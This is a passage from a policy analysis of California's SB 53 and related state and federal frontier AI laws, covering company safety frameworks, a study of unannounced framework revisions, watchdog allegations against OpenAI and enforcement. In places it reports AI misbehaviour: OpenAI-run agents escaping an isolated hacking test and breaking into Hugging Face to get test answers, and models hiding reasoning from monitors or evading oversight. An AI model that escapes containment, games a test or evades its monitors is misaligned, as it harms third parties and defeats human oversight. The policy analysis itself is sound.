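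Outsiders cannot yet tell which of these accounts is right. At a hearing in August 2026, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", Mission Local reported. Without knowing that, legislators can hardly tell whether the law has changed what developers do.

### OpenAI asks for a stronger law

On 21 August 2026, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation, weeks after two of its own models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI wants developers to be required to monitor unreleased models for behaviour that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information, and to strengthen cybersecurity throughout development.

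The company's position had been changing for some time. It opposed SB 1047 and withheld support from SB 53 until Newsom signed it, then backed the New York and Illinois laws. A month before the request, Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, listed published frameworks, incident reporting and independent audits as the core of a common approach for states. He called this "reverse federalism", meaning that matching state laws would become a de facto national standard, and warned against "policy creep" beyond that core.

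Critics saw a commercial motive in OpenAI's request. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Darren Kimura, head of the AI control company AI Squared, as saying that costly requirements could form a "moat" around established companies, though he allowed that the safeguards might be necessary. The $500 million revenue threshold weakens his argument, since it would spare most start-ups unless legislators lowered it. Pranav Dixit of Business Insider suggested another benefit to OpenAI, which could advertise how powerful its unreleased models were and then take credit for slowing them down.

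Others took the request more seriously. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, mocked OpenAI's account of its past support but welcomed the proposal, because the idea that a model could be dangerous before release was still new to policymakers. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, wrote that companies could not complain about an irresponsible race "while fighting commonsense guardrails".

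OpenAI asked the state to require its competitors to adopt safeguards that it had begun to pay for itself, which also fits the view that the law follows what developers already do. It had paused some work on its Astra model until it could install stronger security controls, and said that such measures had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It made these changes after an incident that state officials said fell outside SB 53's reporting rules.

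But OpenAI had not said whether it would monitor models during training if California refused the amendment. If it would do so only when its rivals also had to, the amendment would do more than record existing practice. A Google DeepMind employee who spoke to Dixit doubted that voluntary restraint would spread, and asked whether anyone thought xAI would slow down without being forced to.

In September, OpenAI supported California's two new laws on AI auditors, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) described Governor Newsom's executive order that month as reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed. The resulting recommendations, summarised in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading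 AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), would have the state set baseline standards instead of the companies.

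## The case that the duties hold research back or distort it

On 11 December 2025, ten weeks after Newsom signed SB 53, President Donald Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025). He wrote that American companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation". He argued that separate rules in 50 states would make compliance harder, particularly for start-ups. He also objected that some states were making developers build ideological bias into their models, and that some laws reached beyond the borders of the state that passed them. The order gives a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination as an example and does not name SB 53. The complaint about bias has little to do with SB 53, but the complaints about compliance and reach across state borders could apply to it.

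Because an executive order cannot repeal a state law, Trump told the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He told the Commerce Secretary to identify the most onerous ones, and states with those laws could lose some federal broadband money. The Secretary also had to look for laws that might violate the First Amendment by compelling developers to disclose information. Trump also told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard that would override conflicting state rules. The instructions about disclosure are the most relevant to SB 53.

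Some of the sharpest criticism of California concerns measures other than SB 53. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited regulation, attacked a 2026 order in which Newsom told state agencies to draw up certifications for AI vendors. It objected that the order left terms such as "harmful bias" undefined, and reminded Newsom that he had vetoed SB 1047 because rules should rest on evidence and take account of how a system is used. SB 53 is better defined, with numerical thresholds for deaths, damage, computing power and revenue. The objection about use applies to it more readily, because the act covers models based on the computing power used to train them, regardless of what customers do with them.

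The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, opposed both SB 53 and New York's original bill. Its most severe warning, in *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025), was that New York's bill would force many open AI projects to shut down or leave the state. At the time, the bill required safeguards against unreasonable risks and carried penalties of up to $30 million. The final act that Hochul signed dropped the safeguards requirement and cut the penalties by nine-tenths, so the warning is weak evidence about the law that takes effect in January.

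### Money and staff time

Few people know how to test a model for dangerous capabilities, and writing for regulators takes them away from research. If each member of a 30-person safety team spent a tenth of their time on compliance, the company would lose the equivalent of three researchers from the kind of work the laws are meant to encourage.

There seems to be no published estimate of what SB 53 costs a developer. CCIA has advertised a "$600 billion" dividend from federal pre-emption (a federal law that overrides state laws), but that figure covers state AI regulation in general, so it can't be used as a compliance cost for SB 53. As a rough illustration, a company that hired 20 compliance staff at $500,000 each would spend $10 million a year, which is 2% of revenue for the smallest company in SB 53's large category and 0.1% for one with $10 billion in revenue.

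Meeting only the legal minimum probably costs much less. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes incident reporting as low-cost because the state laws ask for little more than a date and a brief summary. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) calls SB 53 "light-touch" and notes that xAI uses a bare-bones framework, written in general terms, to comply.

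The critics still have a reasonable point that the law puts the heaviest burden on companies that do more than the minimum. A developer that makes many specific promises has to track each one, keep records and ask lawyers about every change, which gives it a reason to promise less.

### Different rules in different states

Only three states have frontier AI laws, and Bullock describes their transparency provisions as substantially identical. Where the laws differ, a developer can usually follow the strictest one, so for now developers face duplicate paperwork more than conflicting demands. For example, an incident report that meets New York's 72-hour deadline also meets California's 15-day deadline.

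The argument is stronger as a prediction. New York's new office can add requirements, Illinois will require audits from 2028, and California legislators introduced two much stricter bills in December 2026. Newsweek reports that AB 1 would send state-assigned evaluators into large developers and let the Office of Emergency Services suspend a model's training. SB 27 would let the same office limit the computing power that developers devote to frontier research. Either bill could hold research back directly, which SB 53 does not do, so someone could reasonably support SB 53 and oppose both.

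The White House has tried to keep other states from imposing similar duties. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that a frontier AI bill by Utah Republican Doug Fiefia died in the state Senate after the administration sent a letter opposing it. Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* describes a legislative framework in which the White House argued that states should not regulate AI development at all because it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with implications for national security.

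This objection would hold even if every state passed the same law. Most large developers operate in California, so its legislators in effect set rules for the whole country. But federal control isn't necessarily lighter. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it. Bullock points out that the company got no due process. None of the three state laws would let a state do anything similar.

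### Start-ups and large companies

Regulation can protect large companies from competition, because they can spread the cost of lawyers and compliance staff over more revenue. Trump made a version of this argument when he said a patchwork of laws would be hardest on start-ups.

SB 53 mostly avoids burdening start-ups. Those below its revenue threshold don't need a frontier AI framework and don't face the act's fines, and few of them can afford to train a model large enough to trigger the act's other duties.

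The argument is stronger against AB 2013, another California law, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) notes that AB 2013 has no size threshold, so start-ups and open-source developers have to comply along with the largest companies.

CCIA made nearly the opposite complaint about SB 53, objecting that it focuses on large developers when small ones can also build risky models. It also wanted the law to state clearly that a developer's duties end when an unaffiliated party substantially modifies its model. This matters for developers that publish their model weights, since anyone can then retrain the model. A developer unsure whether it is responsible for retrained versions might keep the weights private, and outside researchers would lose a model to study.

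### Trade secrets and publishing

Companies that redact trade secrets under SB 53 must still describe what they removed. CCIA would prefer that companies did not have to disclose such information. Even the description of a redaction could help a rival. If a company wrote that it had removed details of a new method for training models to resist manipulation, competitors would learn that the method existed and that the company valued it.

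The risk seems modest because the company chooses how to describe the redaction, the act doesn't require it to disclose training methods, and incident reports and internal-use summaries go to the state in confidence.

Caution about publishing could do more damage to research. Suppose a safety researcher finds that a model sometimes hides its reasoning from the software that monitors it. Before 2026, the researcher might have posted the result within a week. Now a company lawyer may want to know whether the finding contradicts the company's published risk assessment, and whether it is a critical safety incident, which would mean the 15-day reporting period has already begun. The act's good-faith exemption would probably cover the paper, but the review would still take time, and some researchers might not bother to publish minor findings.

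### A reason not to look

A duty to report risks can discourage companies from looking for them. Arnold and Llerena want wider reporting duties, so they have no interest in exaggerating this problem. They warn that if a company has to report only when it carries out a risk assessment, and the law sets no minimum for the assessment, the company has an incentive to skip it or do it less rigorously. SB 53's duty to summarise "any assessment" of the risks from internal use is a duty of this kind.

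An example with invented numbers shows how the incentive works. A developer is considering an optional test of whether its new model can switch off the monitoring on the company's servers. The test costs $1 million and has a 10% chance of finding a serious problem. Finding the problem early would save the company $30 million in later repairs and lost business, so the expected saving is $3 million. If the result stays private, the company runs the test because it expects a net gain of $2 million.

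Now suppose the company has to publish the result. A bad result would cost it $40 million, because customers would leave and the release would be delayed. With a 10% chance of a bad result, the expected cost of disclosure is $4 million, and the test now loses the company $2 million on average. The company could also run a superficial test that costs $200,000 and has only a 2% chance of finding the problem.

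| Choice (millions of dollars) | Cost of test | Expected saving | Expected cost of disclosure | Net value to the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proper test, private result | 1.0 | 3.0 | 0 | +2.0 |
| Proper test, published result | 1.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 | −2.0 |
| Superficial test, published result | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | −0.4 |
| No test | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The company does best by not testing. That makes the model no less dangerous, but nobody learns about the problem, including the people who could have fixed it.

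The company would run the proper test if publishing a bad result cost less than $20 million, or if finding the problem early saved it more than $50 million. The incentive to avoid testing is therefore strongest for dangers that would mostly hurt other people, since the company saves less by finding them.

A mandatory minimum of testing changes the company's choice by adding a penalty for skipping the proper test. The company will run the test if it expects skipping it to cost more than $2 million. SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million per violation would be too small on its own, even if the state caught every violation. With the $10 million maximum in the July 2025 version of the bill, the company would run the test if it saw more than a 20% chance of paying the full fine.

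The law would also have to define an adequate test. If it required only that the monitoring be tested, the company could run the superficial test and lose $400,000 instead of $2 million, and the state would receive a reassuring result that meant very little.

Common requirements could also make disclosure less costly. If every developer had to run the same test, a bad result would look less like one company's carelessness, because some of its rivals would have bad results too. If this reduced the damage from $40 million to $15 million, the proper test would be worth $500,000 to the company, which would run it even without the threat of a fine.

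Confidentiality also weakens the incentive to avoid testing. If the company had to show the result only to state officials, a bad one might cost it $5 million in extra work and awkward questions, and the test would be worth $1.5 million. SB 53 already treats internal-use summaries this way, so the incentive to avoid testing should be weaker for them than for results that companies publish at release. However, confidentiality reduces outside scrutiny. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies anonymise and combine their reports. They also cite the evaluation organisation METR, which argues that reporting at regular intervals, rather than at each release, gives companies less reason to rush their assessments.

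SB 53 itself provides a partial remedy by requiring large developers to carry out the tests they promise in their frameworks. But a company that fears publishing a bad result can leave the test out of its framework. Customers might punish it for this if they assumed the worst about any company that reported no test, though most won't know which tests to expect without a list of required ones.

### Federal proposals to override state law

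Some members of Congress have been trying to override state AI laws since before SB 53 passed. A moratorium proposed in the summer of 2025 would have blocked most state laws aimed at AI and replaced them with what Bullock calls "essentially nothing". Republicans tried again that November, according to *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025).

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) notes that Trahan had already drawn considerable criticism over the idea of overriding state laws. The draft would block state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years but leave in place laws that apply to everyone.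 In exchange, it would create federal duties on transparency, incident reporting and audits.

Industry, civil society and labour groups opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Bullock considered its federal rules the best yet proposed but opposed the draft as written, partly because courts would probably apply the override to more than the three state frontier laws. Trahan's office itself listed AB 2013 and part of a California law on watermarking AI-generated content among the laws the draft would displace.

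The full draft has not been introduced, but on 23 July its sponsors introduced the part about frontier models as a separate bill, H.R. 9925, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would stop states from adopting or enforcing "new substantive obligations" on developers for catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. This override is narrower than the draft's but has no three-year limit. Lawyers could argue about whether "new" exempts the duties already in SB 53, although the ban on enforcement suggests that the sponsors meant to replace them.

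The bill would also do more than SB 53 to make developers look for problems. The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks and for licensed outside verifiers' assessments of the very largest developers. A company would count as large if, over three years, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. That definition would include some heavily funded start-ups that SB 53's revenue threshold leaves out. The Commerce Secretary could suspend the development or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and a company that disobeyed could be fined up to $10 million a day.

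Critics who mainly dislike the patchwork of state laws could therefore welcome the bill, while those who think compliance itself slows research should prefer SB 53. People who want strict rules also object to the bill. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticises both the override and the lack of a channel for whistleblowers to report violations.

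House leaders referred the bill to two committees in July. On 19 November Trahan released a summary of an updated version and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service. Her bill's sponsors will have to reintroduce it if it doesn't pass before the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027. Democrats will control both chambers of that Congress. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith write in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026) that the election could lead to a federal standard but will not end the patchwork of state laws. The New York and Illinois acts take effect on 1 January 2027.

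## Whether published frameworks bind the work they describe

SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own frontier AI framework, but the developer decides which document counts as the framework and can rewrite it. A commitment limits what researchers do only while it remains in that document and someone is willing to enforce it. Outsiders can check the documents much more easily than the research, so most of the evidence so far is about how the documents are worded.

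### How Zhu counted unannounced changes

When a company revises its framework, it usually publishes a changelog or a blog post. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026), of the Oxford Internet Institute, measured how many of the changes a reader could learn about from that account alone. Zhu collected every version that could still be found of 12 developers' frameworks. Seven of the developers had issued at least two labelled versions: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and the South Korean company Naver. Zhu compared 12 pairs of consecutive versions, which contained 710 commitments, with a commitment that lasted through several revisions counted once in each pair.

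Zhu defines a commitment as any statement in which a company commits itself to a practice, whether it writes "must" or only "may". Zhu looked for each commitment from the older version in the newer one and recorded whether the company had kept, strengthened, weakened or removed it, or moved it to another document. Zhu then looked for new commitments.

A change counted as material if it affected at least one of six things:

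- what the commitment covers;
- the threshold or event that triggers it;
- who has to act;
- how strongly the company commits itself;
- how much the company will disclose;
- what follows from a given result.

Material changes include replacing "must" with "may" but not renumbering a paragraph. If a company strengthened a commitment in one respect and weakened it in another, Zhu counted the commitment as weakened.

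Zhu then compared each material change with the company's account of the revision. A change was announced if a reader of the account would know that this commitment, or a clearly identified group containing it, had changed in this direction. It was partly announced if the company named the commitment or the group without saying what had happened to it. It was silent if the company did not mention it at all. The silent revision rate has a strict and a lenient form:

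- strict rate = (silent changes + partly announced changes) ÷ all material changes
- lenient rate = silent changes ÷ all material changes

### Anthropic's revision of February 2026

Anthropic published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 24 February 2026, less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect. Zhu traced 69 commitments from the previous version, 2.2, and found that Anthropic had weakened, removed or relocated 56, strengthened four and left nine materially unchanged. Anthropic had also added 26 commitments.

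| How Anthropic's account treated the change | Number | Share of 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 28 | 33% |
| Partly announced | 31 | 36% |
| Silent | 27 | 31% |

The strict rate is therefore (27 + 31) ÷ 86, or 67%, and the lenient rate is 27 ÷ 86, or 31%.

Anthropic did announce the most important change. In version 2.2 of its framework, it had promised to pause training if a model's capabilities required stronger security than it had in place. In version 3.0, it promised instead to delay development as needed if it had a significant lead and clear evidence that no competitor would soon build a comparable model. Anthropic explained at length why it had loosened commitments of this kind.

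Anthropic was less clear about a rule requiring a comprehensive assessment whenever a model became notably more capable, measured as a fourfold increase in effective computing power. It said that it would now publish risk reports every three to six months, but not that it had dropped the fourfold trigger. It also did not mention that it had removed a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

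Anthropic's account of the revision ran to more than 14,000 words, so brevity doesn't explain what it left out. Zhu found that companies left less unannounced when they listed more separate changes, and that the length of the account mattered less. Both relationships are imprecise because there were so few revisions.

### Most changes to existing promises weakened them

Companies published an account of the changes for eight of the 12 revisions. Those eight revisions contained 392 material changes, and the companies did not mention 30% of them at all, which is the lenient measure of silence. The strict measure also includes 134 changes that a company mentioned too vaguely for a reader to know what had happened, which raises the rate to 64%. Counting by section of the framework instead of by commitment lowers the strict rate to 49%.

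Across all 12 revisions, companies weakened, removed or relocated 230 existing commitments, which made up 75% of the material changes to existing commitments. That doesn't mean the frameworks as a whole became weaker, because the companies also added 173 commitments, and the additions and strengthened commitments together slightly outnumber the 230. Meta's April 2026 revision supplied 57 of the additions, about a third. Counting changes doesn't show whether a new promise to write a report makes up for a lost promise to stop training.

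Companies announced changes that strengthened their frameworks more clearly than changes that weakened them. On the strict reading, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. Zhu observes that decoupling would produce this pattern, since a company keeping up appearances would say less about what it loosens, but draws no conclusion about intent. On the lenient reading, the difference almost disappears, at 33% and 30%, so companies mentioned the two kinds of change about equally often but were vaguer about the weakenings.

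The study's main weakness is that Zhu was the only human who coded the changes. A model from Anthropic's Claude family helped with the first pass, and Zhu then reviewed 244 of the 710 rows individually. Claude models also did all the independent checks, which were three complete re-runs, a blind recoding of 249 disputed rows, and a second coding of a 50-row sample. They agreed closely with Zhu about which changes were material. But the two models that coded the sample had agreement scores of only 0.59 and 0.60 on whether the company had announced a change, below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even a tentative conclusion. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 is what chance would produce.

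The lenient rate depends most on these judgements. It fell from 53% to 30% after Zhu re-examined the disputed rows, while the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. The share of weakenings barely changed, so it is the more reliable finding. Anthropic also made the models that assessed the changes, and its own two revisions account for 165 of the 392. Excluding Anthropic, 67% of the changes to existing commitments were still weakenings.

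### Before and after SB 53 took effect

If SB 53's duty to publish and justify material changes made companies more open about their revisions, the silent revision rate should have fallen. On the strict reading it was 60% for the three revisions published before 1 January 2026 and 67% for the five published after.

The increase is not evidence that the law made companies less open, because the two groups contain different companies. OpenAI appears only in the earlier group. Meta, Microsoft and Naver appear only in the later one, and SB 53 may not cover Naver. Only Anthropic and Google DeepMind appear in both. Anthropic's rate rose from 56% to 67%, and Google DeepMind's fell from 75% to 48%.

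The 392 changes are also, in effect, only eight observations, because all the changes in one revision share the same drafters and the same announcement. If a company writes a vague blog post, dozens of changes count as silent at once. One unusual revision in either group could therefore reverse the result.

The comparison also leaves out some of the most open revisions. Anthropic published a redline, a marked-up copy showing every edit, for five revisions, four of them after SB 53 took effect. Zhu therefore gave these five a rate of zero without tracing most of them. In the one Zhu did trace, the redline showed all five material changes, while someone who read only Anthropic's prose accounts would have missed or misunderstood two.

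The figures show that companies still make unannounced changes to their frameworks despite the duty to justify changes. This is partly because the law's wording lets a company justify a revision in general terms without listing what it changed. The EU's Code of Practice calls for a changelog stating how and why the framework changed, but a company can also write this in general terms. Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment.

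xAI may have fallen short of even the present requirement. Zhu found 44 material changes in its framework of June 2026 and no published account of them. On its face, SB 53 required a justification for a revision of that size, though Zhu does not accuse xAI of breaking the law.

In the same revision, xAI replaced a number with a general standard. It had said it would deploy a system only if the system was dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. It now applies "systemic risk acceptance criteria" with a margin of security. Outsiders could have checked the old promise by running the test, but the new one is so general that it is hard to break. Critics of SB 53 warned that promises would become vaguer once they were enforceable, as xAI's did. However, companies were already moving away from numbers. Google DeepMind removed a figure from its threshold for AI that accelerates AI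 research a week before Newsom signed the act.

Other measures of disclosure do not yet allow a before-and-after comparison. Zhu reports that transparency, as measured by the Foundation Model Transparency Index, improved at first and then declined. The latest edition Zhu cites is from 2025, so it can serve as a baseline for SB 53 but cannot show the law's effects. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve of the companies' frameworks against 65 criteria in 2025, and their scores provide a similar baseline. Neither measure would show whether a company carried out the practices it described.

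### A separate document for the law

Anthropic and OpenAI have each written a second framework to comply with the law and kept the older one as a voluntary policy. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, two weeks before SB 53 took effect. Anthropic said the new document would be its framework under SB 53, while the Responsible Scaling Policy would set out what the company considered best practice, even where that differed from the law.

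OpenAI followed on 28 May 2026 with its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company identifies as its frontier AI framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of its framework under the EU's code. OpenAI (2026) described the older Preparedness Framework as still "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

| Document | Purpose | Main risks covered | Record of changes |
|---|---|---|---|
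| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | Voluntary | Chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, automated research | Redlines for most revisions, but not for version 3.0 |
| Anthropic, Frontier Compliance Framework | SB 53 and other legal requirements | Cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage and loss of control, manipulation | Changelog, but earlier versions no longer available |
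| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Voluntary | Biology, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, among others | Itemised changelog |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | SB 53 and the EU's code | Cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation, loss of control | Changelog promised within 30 days of a material update |

Each pair of documents seems to govern largely the same work. Both of OpenAI's frameworks rely on the same Safety Advisory Group, an internal body that reviews risk decisions, and the new one refers readers to the old one for details of how OpenAI approves deployments. Anthropic changed the threshold for automated research in its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy on 8 July 2026, then revised its legal compliance framework to match on 24 July.

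The documents differ in legal force, however. If Anthropic breaks a promise that appears only in its Responsible Scaling Policy, it has probably not violated SB 53's duty to follow the frontier AI framework, though a court might take a broader view of what counts as the framework. In December, Anthropic wrote that by formalising existing practices the law would ensure that companies couldn't abandon them "quietly". Two months later it openly withdrew its promise to pause training from the Responsible Scaling Policy, which it had declared voluntary. SB 53 therefore had no obvious bearing on the removal of the most restrictive promise Anthropic had made about its own research.

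A promise can also lose detail as it becomes enforceable. In version 2.2 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic said it expected its security audits to include independent checks of its risk assessments, sample-based audits of its controls and attacks by well-known expert testers. The closest surviving text Zhu could find was in the compliance framework, where Anthropic says it regularly tests its security controls and has them independently reviewed. The state can enforce that sentence, but a much less thorough programme would satisfy it.

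OpenAI's legal framework also gives the company discretion. OpenAI estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and it "may" seek advice from outside experts. Its assessment process applies to released models and "in some cases" to models used internally, in connection with the risk of a model circumventing oversight. Its legal department is in charge of the process for updating the document.

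The companies have a reasonable argument for keeping two documents. If every sentence in a safety policy could lead to a fine, lawyers would remove the ambitious ones. A separate voluntary policy lets safety staff set goals they aren't certain of meeting. It can also cover risks that don't meet the legal definition of catastrophe. But the public can no longer assume that the state can enforce a company's best-known safety promises.

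The legal documents have also begun to resemble each other. In August, METR (2025) published a template for such frameworks, drawn mainly from the EU's code, with headings for risk identification, risk analysis and risk acceptance determination. OpenAI uses the same headings in the same order. One would expect this resemblance if the documents were decoupled from the work, but also if companies followed the same code and meant what they wrote.

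### The Midas Project's allegations against OpenAI

The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, has twice publicly accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework. Both disputes depend on how to interpret documents OpenAI wrote.

The first allegation concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026. It was the first model OpenAI treated as "High" for cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI did so as a precaution, and wrote in the *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* that it lacked definitive evidence that the model had reached that level.

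*OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported the Midas Project's argument that a "High" rating also required safeguards against the model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The group said OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place. It relied on the Preparedness Framework because OpenAI had not yet published its separate legal framework.

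OpenAI replied that it needed these safeguards only if a model combined high cyber capability with long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work independently for long periods. It said its tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex. It also conceded that the Preparedness Framework's wording was "ambiguous", and said it had clarified the meaning in the model's safety report. Nathan Calvin of Encode said the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

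The Midas Project also argued that OpenAI could not show that the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier, less advanced model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks independently. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive test for autonomy and relied on indirect ones. To win such a case, the state would have to show either that OpenAI had misread its own policy or, if the court accepted OpenAI's reading, that the model had an ability for which no agreed test exists.

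The Midas Project pointed out that OpenAI could have avoided the dispute by clarifying the Preparedness Framework before the release. Tyler Johnston, its founder, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires companies to do little more than follow a plan they chose themselves.

The second allegation, made in September, concerned the Frontier Governance Framework. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* the group's claim that OpenAI had violated SB 53 at least three times during the year. Since publishing the framework in May, OpenAI had released a preview of GPT-5.6, then GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra. It had not published a risk tier for any of them, although the framework includes tiers for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control.

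The missing tier cited in the complaint is not clear proof that OpenAI broke a promise. OpenAI promised in the framework to publish "details" of its assessments when it launches a model, but did not expressly promise to publish a tier. It uses tiers only where it considers them appropriate and practicable, and it has not defined any for manipulation.

The complaint about loss of control is harder to answer. OpenAI stated in the framework that it estimates the severity and probability of harm from loss of control, and SB 53 requires it to publish summaries of such assessments at release. According to the Midas Project, OpenAI's published evaluations followed the Preparedness Framework, which has no assessment for loss of control. If OpenAI assessed this risk, one would expect a published summary, and if it did not, it may have broken its own framework.

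OpenAI's definition of loss of control includes AI self-improvement, which the Preparedness Framework also covers, so OpenAI might argue that it does assess part of the risk. But the definition also includes models that deceive people or evade human control. OpenAI told Forlini that it was "confident" in its compliance and that the Preparedness Framework remained its foundation, which does not explain where it published an assessment of deception or evasion.

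The February complaint would be harder to bring under the newer framework. In the Preparedness Framework, a "High" rating led to particular safeguards, so the Midas Project could ask whether OpenAI had installed them. In the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI promises "appropriate" safeguards without tying specific ones to specific tiers. OpenAI still promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, but it decides what is acceptable.

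### What officials have done

In February, the Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing California's AI laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. It has been more open about the July attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face. At the end of September, Attorney General Rob Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI as part of a formal investigation into that attack. The office announced the subpoena in *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (California Attorney General, 2026) and added that it was monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law. In *Rob Bonta*, Cheng (2026) quoted the Attorney General as saying that his team was "looking very closely" at both OpenAI and Anthropic.

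California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI in mid-November. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites, on its first page, a public nuisance law and California's unfair competition law, which can also cover violations of other statutes. It alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous, using a flawed environment and without proper oversight, and that it deliberately leaves out or removes safeguards while training and experimenting with its models. No court has yet ruled on these claims.

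The lawsuit could affect research more directly than a fine under SB 53 because the state is asking for an injunction, which could require OpenAI to change how it tests unreleased models. The state also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public by saying that it ran these tests under strict control and constant oversight. A company's published statements about safety can therefore create legal risk even when they are not in its frontier AI framework.

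The European Commission now has stronger powers over the same documents. Stan (2026) notes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release, restrict their sale and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. For a company with €10 billion in turnover, 3% would be €300 million, compared with SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation.

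In its first known step, the Commission asked more than 30 AI companies on 1 September for information about safety, security and copyright, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026). Such a request does not mean that the Commission suspects a breach. But companies that have signed the EU's code must send the Commission's AI Office every framework update within five business days, so its staff could repeat Zhu's comparison for each of them without any new law.

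### Practices that changed because of a legal duty

The clearest case of a company citing the law as its reason for changing a practice is Microsoft's decision to review its framework less often. Microsoft had promised to discuss possible improvements every six months. In February 2026, it changed this to at least every twelve months "to align with regulatory obligations", according to its changelog. SB 53 and the EU's code both require a review at least once a year, so Microsoft could have kept the six-month schedule, but it adopted the legal minimum. The change affects only how often staff review a document, so its effect on research may be small.

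Legal duties may have added to companies' work on large-scale manipulation, one of the risks that EU law covers. Anthropic added early risk tiers for harmful manipulation to its compliance framework in March 2026, but does not list the subject among the thresholds in its voluntary policy. OpenAI says it is in the early stages of developing a way to assess the risk, and suggests that monitoring models after release may work better than testing them beforehand. If either company now runs manipulation tests that it would not otherwise have run, the law has influenced the direction of its safety research. The frameworks show that the companies have taken up the subject, but not that anyone has run a new experiment.

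The best evidence that a framework can interrupt research comes from OpenAI's voluntary Preparedness Framework. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI paused work on Astra because it could not rule out that the model had reached "Critical" cyber capability, the framework's highest level. Goryachev (2026), in *OpenAI's Own AI Governance Framework Just Paused a Model It Hasn't Released*, reported that the company moved the model into isolated testing and promised an outside evaluation. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September with a "Critical" rating for cybersecurity.

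The pause is evidence that safety frameworks are not only for show, because researchers stopped work on a valuable model. It is much weaker evidence that SB 53 changed OpenAI's behavior. OpenAI acted under the policy that it does not designate as its legal framework, weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, when it had other strong reasons to be careful.

OpenAI's board has also delayed model releases. Zico Kolter testified in court that the board's Safety and Security Committee had twice formally asked for a delay, and that its requests for more information had held up releases on many other occasions. He said the company had not resisted. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that campaigns on OpenAI's governance, quotes this testimony but notes that details of when and why the committee used these powers are lacking. The delays may therefore have come before SB 53 took effect.

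## Whether reporting duties reach the testing and internal use of models

In July 2026, AI agents escaped from an isolated test of their hacking ability and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents ran on OpenAI models, at least one of which was unreleased. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the agents were trying to get the answers to the test and accessed five customer datasets.

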